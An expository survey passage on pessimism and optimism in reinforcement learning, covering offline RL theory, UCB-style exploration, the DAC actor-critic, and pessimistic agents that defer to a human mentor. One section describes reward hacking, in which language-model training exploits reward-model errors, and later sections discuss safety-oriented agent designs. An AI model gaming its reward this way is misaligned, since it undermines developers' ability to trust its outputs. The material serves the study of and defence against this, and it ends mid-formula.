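Earlier guarantees required the dataset to cover every policy the agent might consider. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes how pessimism relaxes this requirement from all-policy coverage to single-policy coverage. Good data on one good policy is enough, and the agent doesn't need to know in advance which one.

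Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage by a number C*. For a single decision, a C* of 4 means the best action makes up at least a quarter of the data. With N trials, the pessimist's average loss is at most proportional to √(C*/N), apart from a logarithmic factor. No method can improve on this rate in the worst case when C* is 2 or more.

When C* is below 2, the best action makes up more than half of the data, so an agent can do much better by copying the most common action. Its average loss then falls exponentially as N grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single setting of their penalty achieves the best rate both here and at higher values of C*. When the agent must instead choose an action for each of several situations, a single setting does achieve the best possible rate at every level of coverage, apart from logarithmic factors, and the agent doesn't need to know whether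 the data came from an expert.

### Why no rule is best on every dataset

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether offline learners should be pessimistic depends on how one compares the rules. The paper studies a single choice among k actions with means between 0 and 1, where the dataset contains a fixed number of trials of each action. An algorithm's regret is the best action's mean minus the mean of the action it picks, averaged over possible datasets.

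Their first result is that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules are all minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that the worst-case regret of each is close to the lowest any algorithm can achieve. Let β be √(2 log(k/δ)) and let m be the number of trials of the least-tried action. With high probability, every sample mean is within β/√m of the true mean. If c is between −β and β, the adjustment adds at most another β/√m of error, so each index is within 2β/√m of the true mean. The chosen action is then at most 4β/√m worse than the best one, whatever the sign of c. No algorithm can avoid a worst-case regret proportional to 1/√m, because the agent has too little data to tell whether the least-tried action is the best or a bad one.

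The second result is that no algorithm is best in every environment, even approximately. The proof uses two actions and two mirror-image environments, where the first action is better in the first environment and the second is better in the second. A rule biased towards the first action has very low regret in the first environment and higher regret in the second. The opposite bias reverses this, and no single rule can match the lower regret in both environments. For any algorithm, there is an environment where its regret exceeds that of some other minimax-optimal algorithm by a factor that grows exponentially with √m. Agents that can experiment don't have this limitation, since some online algorithms are asymptotically optimal in every environment.

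The best rule therefore depends on which actions the data covers. The pessimist does well if at least one good action has many trials. The optimist does well if all the bad actions have many trials, because it can then rule them out. If the data covers only bad actions, the pessimist picks one of them, while the optimist picks an untried good one. If the data covers only good actions, the optimist picks an untried bad one. The neutral rule has a strong guarantee only when some good action and every action worse than it have many trials, and then the other two rules also do well.

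Xiao and colleagues checked this in simulations with 100 actions whose means were spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each rule 500 times per dataset. The pessimistic rule had the lowest regret when either the best or the tenth-best action supplied 30% of the data and the other 99 shared the rest. The optimistic rule had the lowest regret when either the best action or the ten best had very few trials and the others shared the remaining data equally.

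The pessimist's condition is more likely to be met by chance. Suppose that a random 5 of 10 actions have unlimited data and the others have one trial each. The optimist's regret bound can match or beat the pessimist's only if the five actions with unlimited data are the five worst, which has a probability of 1 in 252. This result is about bounds rather than actual regret, but further simulations were consistent with it. With two actions, the pessimist and the optimist each did better in half of the environments. As the number of actions grew, the share in which the pessimist did better quickly approached 100%.

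Xiao and colleagues also propose a criterion that restores a more general case for pessimism. They divide an algorithm's regret by the difficulty of the problem, defined as the error a good statistician would make in estimating the best action's value if told which action it is. When the data allows a precise estimate of that value, the problem counts as easy, and regret on it counts for more. By this criterion, the pessimistic rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the optimistic and neutral rules can be arbitrarily worse.

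The weighting matters a great deal because it gives an agent little penalty for missing a good action that hardly appears in the data. This is reasonable when competent people, such as doctors or experienced drivers, produced the data, because their records probably contain good actions, but much less so when the data came from random or incompetent behaviour. The choice between pessimism and optimism therefore depends partly on a judgement about whoever collected the data, and the data alone may not be enough to make that judgement.

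### Poor data is not the same as danger

All of these results concern expected return when data is poor, not catastrophe. As trials accumulate, the penalty c/√n shrinks to zero, leaving only the mean. In the running example, the risky action's returns have a standard deviation of about 30. If a learner subtracts two standard errors from the sample mean and has seen the loss of 200 in exactly 2% of its trials, it prefers the risky action to a sure 10 once it has more than 1,296 trials. By then it has ample data on the danger and accepts it, as any agent that maximises the mean would.

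Before the agent has seen a loss, pessimism can help only if the designer knows how bad the outcomes could be. After 20 trials that all returned 16, the data has no spread, so a learner that estimates its standard error from the data subtracts nothing and takes the risky action. If the designer knows that returns can range from −200 to 16, the learner can instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a 95% lower limit of 16 − 264/√n for the mean after n trials. It then avoids the risky action until it has seen about 1,940 trials without a loss. If the possible loss were 2,000,000, it would need about 166 billion trials.

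An agent that should avoid a danger it knows well therefore needs another rule as well, such as CVaR applied to the returns themselves.

### From conservative Q-learning to its successors

Deep reinforcement learning makes the optimiser's curse worse. A typical agent bases each value estimate on the highest estimated value in the next state, so it takes a maximum of noisy estimates at every step. Clipped double Q-learning partly corrects this by training two value estimates and using the lower one. In 2020, conservative Q-learning (CQL) went further by adding a term to the training objective that lowers the estimated values of actions relative to those of actions in the dataset. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, presents CQL as a practical way to use a lower bound on value.

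Newer methods have overtaken CQL, and some drop the penalty altogether. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, NEUBAY, which fits 100 models of the environment to the same data. The models tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ elsewhere. The agent is trained to maximise its mean return across all the models, and it has a memory, so it can adjust its behaviour after seeing how its first actions turn out.

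The table compares CQL and NEUBAY with VIPO, a pessimistic method from 2025. The scores come from 12 datasets in D4RL, a standard benchmark of simulated walking and running robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy, and a score of 100 matches an expert. Each of the middle columns averages three datasets. Random data comes from an untrained policy, medium data from a partly trained one, and medium-expert data from a mixture of partly trained and expert policies.

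| Method | Random data | Medium data | Medium-expert data | All 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 14.0 | 62.8 | 100.3 | 61.6 |
| VIPO | 32.0 | 93.6 | 113.6 | 83.6 |
| NEUBAY | 31.9 | 79.7 | 115.0 | 80.1 |

VIPO has the best overall average, but NEUBAY comes close without any penalty. NEUBAY is weak when the data covers only a narrow range of behaviour. Across 33 datasets from several benchmarks, it was among the best methods on 5 of 11 with low-quality data and 5 of 7 with medium-quality data and moderate coverage, but only 3 of 15 with medium-quality data and narrow coverage. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, it averaged 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best comparable method.

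Ni and colleagues also tested NEUBAY with an added penalty. On the 12 robot datasets, a small penalty made almost no difference to the average score, and the largest one cut it from 80.1 to 57.4. The effect varied widely by task, as the right penalty raised the score on one narrow dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, but even the smallest one cut the average on four AntMaze tasks from 43.2 to 5.0.

Dropping pessimism also requires some other protection against overestimation. NEUBAY uses long simulated runs, often of several hundred steps, so that more of each estimate comes from predicted rewards and less from a guess about the value of the final state. When the researchers shortened these runs by lowering the level of uncertainty at which they stop, its average fell from 80.1 to 22.5. *A Tutorial* mentions that normalising a network's internal features or periodically resetting parts of it might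 also replace pessimism.

Scores on these benchmarks overstate how well offline methods would work without access to the environment. Ni and colleagues followed common practice and tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which an offline learner is not supposed to be able to do. A hospital, for example, could not test ten levels of pessimism on its patients to find the best one. A high average score is also weak evidence of safety, because a robot that falls over in a simulator does no damage.

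### When conservatism helps and when it gets in the way

The value of pessimism depends heavily on whether the agent can keep learning after training. In a simple test by Ni and colleagues, one of two actions gives a reward half of the time, and the dataset has no trials of the other. The agent then makes 100 choices. With a large enough penalty, it always picks the familiar action. Without one, it briefly tries the unfamiliar action and keeps whichever seems better. This slightly lowers its total reward if the unfamiliar action is worse and clearly raises it if the unfamiliar action is better. The advantage depends on a bad trial doing no lasting harm, and Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

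In the position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training is increasingly a first stage, followed by further learning or adaptation during use. An agent that has learned to give a good action almost no probability may never find out that it is good. They therefore want offline training to preserve the agent's ability to explore and correct itself. They accept that an adaptive policy can still be risk-averse, so their proposal does not require a designer to give up caution.

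Conservatism is also reputed to make agents perform worse in unfamiliar settings. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of the pessimism matters more than its amount. Their example is a robot arm that must reach a target at the centre of a circle. It trains with its shoulder at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, and must then reach the target from any other point on the circle. Rotating the setup doesn't change the task, so it shouldn't change the values of the arm's actions.

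It has been proved that, under idealised conditions, pessimism of any size does not harm generalisation if it treats rotated versions of a situation alike and still leaves a clear enough gap between good and bad actions. Much milder pessimism can guarantee failure in new positions if it treats rotated versions differently. This is consistent with the simple index, where a penalty affects the choice only if it differs between actions.

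Real datasets rarely cover equivalent situations equally, so penalties based on data tend to treat those situations differently. A designer can counter this by training on rotated copies of the data. In tests with CQL and another offline method, requiring the final policy to act consistently across rotations worked better than only adding the copies to the dataset. Both approaches require knowing which situations are equivalent, which is easy for a rotating arm but harder for most real tasks.

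### Pessimistic reward models for language models

Developers of language models face the same curse when they train on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model that predicts which responses people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Because the reward model is estimated from limited data and the training searches a vast space of responses, it tends to find ones that the reward model overrates, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

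*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) attributes over-optimization to a lack of pessimism. Standard training and direct preference optimization, a popular alternative that skips the separate reward model, both treat the estimated reward as exact. They therefore favour a response that scores slightly higher than another, even when its score is far less certain.

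The effect is easiest to see in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested this with a small Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As N grew, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. The extra responses gave the reward model more chances to pick a wrong answer that it overrated.

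They then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses. It predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from each score. Accuracy at N = 512 rose to 81.1%. Exploration research uses this kind of error in the opposite way, rewarding an agent for visiting states where such a network predicts badly.

| Accuracy at N = 512 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
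|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

In the last row, Yu and colleagues ignored the reward model's scores and picked the most typical response. This did almost as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tests, which contain harder mathematics and other kinds of reasoning. The penalty network had trained only on GSM8K. On the unfamiliar tests, using the reward model's scores gave worse results than ignoring them, and subtracting a penalty only partly fixed the problem.

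Another approach trains several reward models and treats their disagreement as a sign of ignorance. Developers can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are special cases or approximations of one formula:

pessimistic reward = −b log E[exp(−r/b)]

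Here r is the reward, E is the average over the reward models, and b sets the degree of caution. A very large b gives the average score, and a b close to 0 gives the lowest. Under exponential utility with b = 50, the same formula gave −29.5 as the sure return equivalent to the risky action. In this case it makes the agent cautious about disagreement between the reward models instead of about chance.

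Suppose that eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The average is 0.6. With b = 1 the formula gives 0.18, and with b = 0.1 it gives −0.84, close to the lowest score. The variance rule, which is exact only if the scores follow a normal distribution, gives 0.28 and −2.6 for the same values of b. The −2.6 is below every model's score, so the approximation can be far too pessimistic when b is small. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default, because a small group of reward models provides too few scores to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. With five models, even the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%.

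These methods protect the agent only if the reward models disagree where they are wrong. Hahami and colleagues therefore call for calibration, meaning that the measured uncertainty should match the real errors. The usual way of training reward models works against this, because it treats slight and strong preferences alike. Models trained on similar data can also share a mistake. If all ten overrate confident but false answers, the variance is close to zero and even the lowest score is too high. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises responses whose internal representation in the reward model differs from that of ordinary responses. This can flag an unusual answer even when every model gives it a high score, but it would miss a false answer that looks ordinary.

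## Optimism as a way to explore

Unlike an offline learner, an agent that is still acting can try an action with little data to find out whether it is better than it looks. This is the argument for ranking actions by a high estimate of their value. An optimistic choice either yields a high return or produces data that lowers the estimate.

An agent that always takes the action with the highest sample mean lacks this self-correction. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and each otherwise gives 0. If the agent tries each action once, there is a 6% chance that A gives 0 and B gives 1. A's sample mean is then zero and B's stays above zero forever, so the agent never tries A again and gets 0.3 less reward per choice, on average, than A would give.

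### The upper-confidence-bound rule

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple optimistic rule called UCB1, for repeated choices among actions whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent tries every action once, then always takes the one with the highest index:

index = sample mean + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of choices so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. This is the index from the discussion of offline learning, with a positive c that grows slowly over time. Suppose the agent has this record after 100 choices.

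| Action | Trials | Sample mean | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.9 | 0.339 | 1.239 |
| B | 20 | 0.6 | 0.679 | 1.279 |

The agent takes B, although A has the higher mean. If the reward is 1, B's index rises to 1.282 and the agent takes B again. If the reward is 0, B's index falls to 1.234, just below A's new index of 1.240, and the agent goes back to A. Since the bonus grows with t, the agent eventually retries any action it has neglected.

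Regret here means the total reward an agent can expect to lose by not always taking the best action. *bandit theory part i* (2016) gives a short argument for why UCB1 keeps it low. Each sample mean is very likely to be within its bonus of the true mean. When this holds, A's index is at least 0.9, so the agent takes B only if B's index is at least that high. B's index is at most 0.6 plus twice its bonus, so for the agent to take B, that bonus must be at least 0.15. This is impossible once the agent has tried B more than 8 ln t / 0.3² times.

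The theorem of Auer and colleagues limits the regret in this example to about 308 over 100,000 choices and about 370 over a million. An agent that picks an action at random 10% of the time takes B in at least 5% of its choices, which adds up to a regret of about 1,500 over 100,000 choices and 15,000 over a million. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices, so UCB1's logarithmic growth is the best possible.

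Other rules can outperform UCB1 in practice, despite its guarantee. In simulations on seven problems, Auer and colleagues found that random exploration at a steadily falling rate almost always did best if they tuned the rate to the problem, but its performance dropped quickly if the rate was badly chosen. A variant of UCB1 that also estimates the variance of each action's rewards did about as well in most cases without tuning, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

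### Mistakes the agent can undo

In this example, a bad choice costs one reward and leaves the next choice unchanged. In most environments an action also affects which state the agent is in, so a mistake can have a longer effect. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the optimistic approach to this case with an algorithm called UCRL2:

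1. From the data so far, work out which rewards and transition probabilities are still plausible for every state and action.
2. Among all the plausible models, find the one that allows the highest average reward.
3. Follow the best policy for that model until the number of trials of some action in some state has doubled, then start again.

With S states, A actions and T steps, the regret is at most

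34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number D is the diameter of the environment. For each pair of states, one takes the average number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from the first to the second, and D is the largest of these averages. Regret per step therefore shrinks towards zero, though the guarantee can take a long time to say anything useful. With 20 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and 95% confidence, the bound is lower than the largest possible regret only after about 4.7 billion steps.

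If the agent can enter a state from which it cannot return, the diameter D is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Jaksch and colleagues remark that a finite diameter seems necessary for any interesting bound of this kind, because an agent that explores may end up in a bad part of the environment and need a way back. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) makes a similar assumption, called recoverability, for a much wider class of environments. An environment is recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible for a while and then switches to the best policy can still get most of the value of an agent that followed the best policy from the start.

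The sure and risky actions from the running example show what happens without this assumption. Suppose an agent uses UCB1 with the bonus scaled up to the range of returns, from −200 to 16. The bonuses are so large at first that the agent takes both actions about equally often. If no loss occurred, it would take the risky action about 53 times in its first 100 choices, so it has a 66% chance of losing 200 at least once. The loss helps the agent learn which action is better, but the agent can use what it learned only if it survives.

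### An optimist with a list of possible worlds

Optimism can also work in environments that don't have a fixed set of recurring states. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, describe an agent that starts with a finite list of possible environments that includes the true one. In the simplest case, all of them are deterministic. The agent finds the environment in which it could earn the most reward and follows the best policy for it. When an observation contradicts an environment, the agent crosses it off the list. If the agent was acting on that environment, it switches to the most promising one left.

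The list is finite, so the contradictions must eventually stop. From then on, the agent receives exactly what its chosen environment predicts, and no remaining environment, including the true one, allows a higher return. The agent therefore acts optimally even if its chosen environment is false. With 100 environments and a discount factor of 0.9, it falls short of the best achievable return by more than 0.1 on at most about 4,560 steps.

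Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, also defend this behaviour as rational in a weaker sense than usual. Their optimist has a set of probability distributions and accepts a bet if at least one of them gives it a positive expected return. It therefore acts on the best mean over the set, whereas an agent that uses a coherent risk measure acts on the worst. The optimist may be willing to take either side of the same bet, which looks foolish for a single decision. But when an agent can learn about the world only by accepting bets, early losses can lead to higher gains later.

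Optimism differs from curiosity for its own sake. If one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, an agent that explores whatever is most uncertain takes the first. An optimist never does, because the first option's best return is lower than the second's worst. If a third option returns between 0.2 and 0.85, the optimist takes it because it has the highest possible return, although the second has a higher midpoint.

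The guarantee compares the agent only with the best it can do from its current position. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent could satisfy such a guarantee by destroying itself, since every policy is equally good after that.

### Why chance should not earn a bonus

UCB1's bonus shrinks as the agent gathers data, but a high quantile of the return distribution does not. In the running example, the long shot's 95% quantile is still 90 after a million trials, so an agent that acts on that quantile keeps taking the long shot. Over 1,000 choices it earns 9,000 on average, compared with 10,000 from the sure action, and it learns almost nothing from the last 900.

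*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) explains that the spread of an agent's learned quantiles reflects both the randomness of the environment and errors in the estimates. Only the errors shrink with more data, so an exploration bonus based on the spread keeps drawing the agent to actions with high variance even after the errors have shrunk.

The paper's remedy is to shrink the bonus over time. The survey of related work in *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) describes a later method that moves the agent from risk-seeking to risk-averse behaviour on a schedule. A schedule is easy to add, but it depends on training time rather than on what the agent knows. An agent that first reaches some part of the environment late in training therefore gets little encouragement to explore it. *OVD-Explorer* (2023) instead estimates uncertainty due to ignorance separately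 from uncertainty due to noise, and makes the agent optimistic about what it doesn't know and pessimistic about noise.

*Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that teams of agents learned faster and performed better with a risk-seeking exploration rule than with other exploration methods. This may be because an agent's teammates seem to behave randomly while they are still learning, so a high quantile may show what the team could achieve with better coordination. Unlike the odds of the long shot, coordination can improve with practice.

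### One actor to learn, another to explore

Deep reinforcement learning needs both attitudes. Optimism helps an agent find good actions, while pessimism keeps overestimated values from spreading. The Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic (DAC), which Nauman and Cygan (2025), in *Decoupled Policy Actor-Critic*, introduced, assigns the two jobs to separate networks. An actor is a network that chooses actions, and a critic is one that estimates their value. DAC has two actors and two critics, and values an action by

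value = average of the critics + β × half the difference between them

Setting β = −1 gives the lower of the two estimates, as in clipped double Q-learning, and β = 1 gives the higher. Suppose one critic values an action at 8 and the other values it at 12, while both value a second action at 9. A pessimist (β = −1) takes the second action because 9 is higher than 8, while an optimist (β = 1) takes the first because 12 is higher than 9.

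During training, the optimistic actor chooses every action in the environment, and DAC stores the results. The critics learn from these records, but their targets use the pessimistic actor's choice in the next state and a pessimistic value for it. The researchers also evaluate the pessimistic actor at the end. The optimistic actor can therefore favor an unusual action without raising the values from which the critics and the pessimistic actor learn.

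If the two actors differ too much, the pessimist has to learn from data that hardly covers the actions it would take. DAC therefore penalises the optimist for differing from the pessimist. If the difference exceeds a target, DAC lowers the optimist's β and raises the penalty, and if the difference is too small, it does the reverse. An earlier method by Moskovitz and colleagues (2021) also adjusted optimism during training, by treating the choice between an optimistic and a pessimistic setting as a separate bandit problem.

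Nauman and Cygan tested DAC on 30 simulated tasks in which bodies move or handle objects, with a million steps and ten runs per task. DAC matched the final performance of the best competing method of its type after 60% of the steps, and took about 15% more computing time than soft actor-critic, a standard pessimistic method. They also removed parts of the design and compared the reduced versions with the full one on 15 tasks, using either 2 or 16 learning updates per step.

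| Version | 2 updates | 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Full DAC | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Without automatic adjustment | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Without the penalty for drifting apart | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Optimistic actor only | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The last row is strong evidence that optimism is useful here only alongside a separate pessimist. Automatic adjustment matters much less.

Nauman and Cygan interpret both actors as maximising an exponential utility, one risk-averse and the other risk-seeking. The match is approximate, because their derivation gives an adjustment based on the variance of the critics' estimates, while the algorithm uses the standard deviation. The risk here is error in the critics' estimates, which two critics can measure only crudely. Distributional methods usually apply risk attitudes to randomness in the returns instead, as Nauman and Cygan (2023) observe in an earlier version of the paper,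 *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*.

DEVOTE, the method in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), tries to better measure how unfamiliar an action is. It trains one network to cancel the output of another function on the states and actions in its memory. Any output left over indicates that an action is unfamiliar. Another network predicts how much unfamiliarity the agent would meet later, so the optimistic actor can head for a distant unexplored area. A second actor doesn't use the unfamiliarity bonus and supplies the learning targets. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) adds optimism to agents that plan with a learned model of the environment, and reports improvements especially where rewards are rare.

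None of this makes training cautious. DAC's pessimist cannot prevent accidents during training, because it does not act then. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that must keep the CVaR of some cost, such as damage, within a limit. Its explorer uses a high estimate of the reward and a low estimate of the cost, so it assumes the least danger where the agent is most uncertain. Brunskill (2019) found that optimism also speeds up learning to maximise CVaR, but warned that the method does not suit extremely high stakes.

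### An agent that tries everything

The most general objection to optimistic exploration, and to other thorough kinds of exploration, is a theorem about strongly asymptotically optimal agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020). An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best achievable from wherever it is, in every environment that a computer could simulate. This requirement is weaker than low regret, because an agent in a trap can still meet it by doing as well as the trap allows.

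The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would bring the event about with at least some minimum probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or no longer able to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can't even harm itself must have lost most of its powers.

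The proof first shows that the agent must try everything, over and over:

1. Suppose the agent carries out some plan only seven times, although the situation in which it could do so keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the true one until someone carries out the plan an eighth time, and then gives maximal rewards forever.
3. The agent never makes the eighth attempt, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
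4. In the second environment, it keeps passing up a chance of maximal rewards, and what it gets instead stays clearly below that. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption.

The same argument works for any finite number of attempts, so the agent carries out every computable plan, including plans that could destroy it, infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. If one such plan has a 1% chance of being fatal each time it is tried, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 459 attempts, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

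A slightly weaker result holds for agents that become optimal only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues add that every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time tries everything, even if a heaven exists.

One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

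### What the theorem leaves open

The obvious response is to stop asking for optimality in every computable environment. An agent that weighs hypotheses by their probability can decide that a far-fetched one, such as "heaven after the eighth attempt", is not worth testing. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 forever, which has a prior probability of 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that maximises its mean return should experiment early, since a single try at the start raises its expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the action will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent should stop, accepting a small chance of missing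 a better reward forever.

UCB1, UCRL2 and DAC are not guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment either, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. They can still fall into traps, since the guarantees for UCB1 and UCRL2 assume there are none, and DAC has no guarantees. The theorem also gives no timescale. An agent might run usefully for centuries before the exploration the theorem describes is fatal, although the example with the risky action shows that ruin can also happen within 100 choices.

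The theorem assumes an environment that never restarts. A simulator or game restarts after the agent is destroyed, so the agent can try everything and keep what it learns. The experiments with DAC fall into this category. But even thorough exploration of a simulator cannot reveal where the simulator is wrong about the world, and an agent that keeps exploring after deployment again risks destruction without a restart.

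Bounded exploration restricts what the agent may try. Cohen and colleagues list methods that allow only actions from which the agent can probably return to its current state, or that probably lead to states similar to ones it has seen. Such an agent may never find the best policy, and it has to judge whether an action is reversible before taking it. Sunehag and Hutter suggest a version for an agent with a list of possible environments. A pessimist first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in any of them, and an optimist chooses among the rest. If every available action is disastrous in some environment, none remain, and the agent must either reconsider the actions it ruled out or let a mentor explore, as Cohen and colleagues propose.

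## Pessimism combined with asking a mentor

A cautious agent can leave exploration to a trusted human or policy, called a mentor. The agent acts only when even a low estimate of the return is good, and otherwise asks the mentor to decide. In *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Michael Cohen (2023) defends this kind of pessimism as a way to make AI safe, if the agent can measure well how much it doesn't know.

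The mentor has an easier job than a supervisor who watches the agent and blocks dangerous actions. The mentor only has to act safely when asked, while the supervisor has to recognise the danger in a plan that may be too complex for a person to follow.

### How the pessimistic agent decides

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that works this way. It starts with a list of world-models, which may be infinite. Each one predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. The agent gives each world-model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent scales returns to the same range. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic it is. At every step, the agent does the following:

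1. Rank the world-models by posterior weight, which is their probability given the history so far.
2. Keep the top models until they cover more than β of the total weight.
3. Find each policy's lowest expected return among the models kept.
4. Pick the policy whose lowest expected return is highest. Call that figure the pessimistic value.
5. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model (a guess at the mentor's policy) at random, according to their posterior weights, and work out what the mentor-model would earn in that world-model.
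6. Defer to the mentor if this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0. Otherwise, follow the chosen policy.

Suppose the agent has three world-models and is considering two plans, with these expected returns.

| World-model | Posterior weight | Familiar plan | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
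| C | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that maximised the mean would choose the new plan, whose mean return is 0.84, against 0.57 for the familiar plan. A pessimist with β = 0.95 would also choose it, because models A and B cover 96% of the weight, so it ignores C. With β = 0.97, the agent keeps all three models and prefers the familiar plan, which is then worth 0.5, while the new plan is worth 0. Suppose the mentor-model it draws would earn 0.7. If the agent picks the margin uniformly between 0 and 2, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, it defers with probability 10%. If model C also gave the familiar plan a return of 0, the agent would be certain to defer.

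This pessimism accounts for the agent's uncertainty about which world-model is correct, but not for the risk of a bad outcome within a model, because the agent takes the mean return within each one. If the risky action in the running example had a one-in-fifty chance of losing 200 in every model, the agent would prefer it to the sure action, whatever the value of β. If the agent was instead 98% confident that the risky action always returns 16 and 2% confident that it always returns −200, it would prefer the risky action at β = 0.95 and the sure one at β = 0.99.

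The rule is at least as cautious as acting on a quantile of the expected returns across models. Models that cover more than β of the weight must include at least one from the worst 1 − β, so the lowest value among them is at or below the 1 − β quantile, and can be far below it. For example, a dangerous model with a weight of 3% ranks first by weight if hundreds of harmless models share the other 97%. An agent with β = 0.9 then takes the danger into account, while an agent that acts on the 10% quantile ignores it.

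### Three theorems and a twin world

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's world-models include the true environment, that its mentor-models include the mentor's policy, and that the rewards it actually receives never fall below some fixed positive number. They do not assume that situations recur or that the agent can recover from mistakes. They prove three main results.

- Performance: with probability 1, the expected return of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero.
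- Self-sufficiency: with probability 1, the agent's probability of deferring to the mentor falls towards zero.
- Respect for precedent: as β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never makes a given event happen for the first time. Either the mentor causes it first or it never happens.

The result about precedent also requires that the agent's list include every world-model a computer could run within some limit on time and memory, and that the event be detectable within a related limit. Designers need to know only roughly how hard the event would be to detect. They don't have to describe it or even think of it.

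The proof imagines a twin of the true environment:

1. The twin is identical to the true environment until the event happens, after which every reward in it is 0.
2. As long as the event has not happened, both have predicted every observation equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
3. If β is high enough, the twin is therefore always among the models that the agent keeps.
4. In the twin, an action that causes the event earns nothing, so its pessimistic value is 0. The agent either finds a better action or defers.

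The pessimistic agent avoids every new event in case it leads to hell, which reverses the argument that an asymptotically optimal agent must test every plan in case it leads to heaven.

The event can also be "the agent does something the mentor would never do". If a computer can check for this event within the limit, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes it. The agent still does more than imitate the mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually chooses heads more than half of the time, whatever the value of β.

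The paper gives only an informal argument that the agent would do much better than a human mentor at complex tasks. People often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, and an agent with β = 0.99 could exploit those patterns. This seems plausible, but the theorem about precedent may need a β much closer to 1.

### How much pessimism safety takes

The probability that the agent respects precedent is at least

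1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

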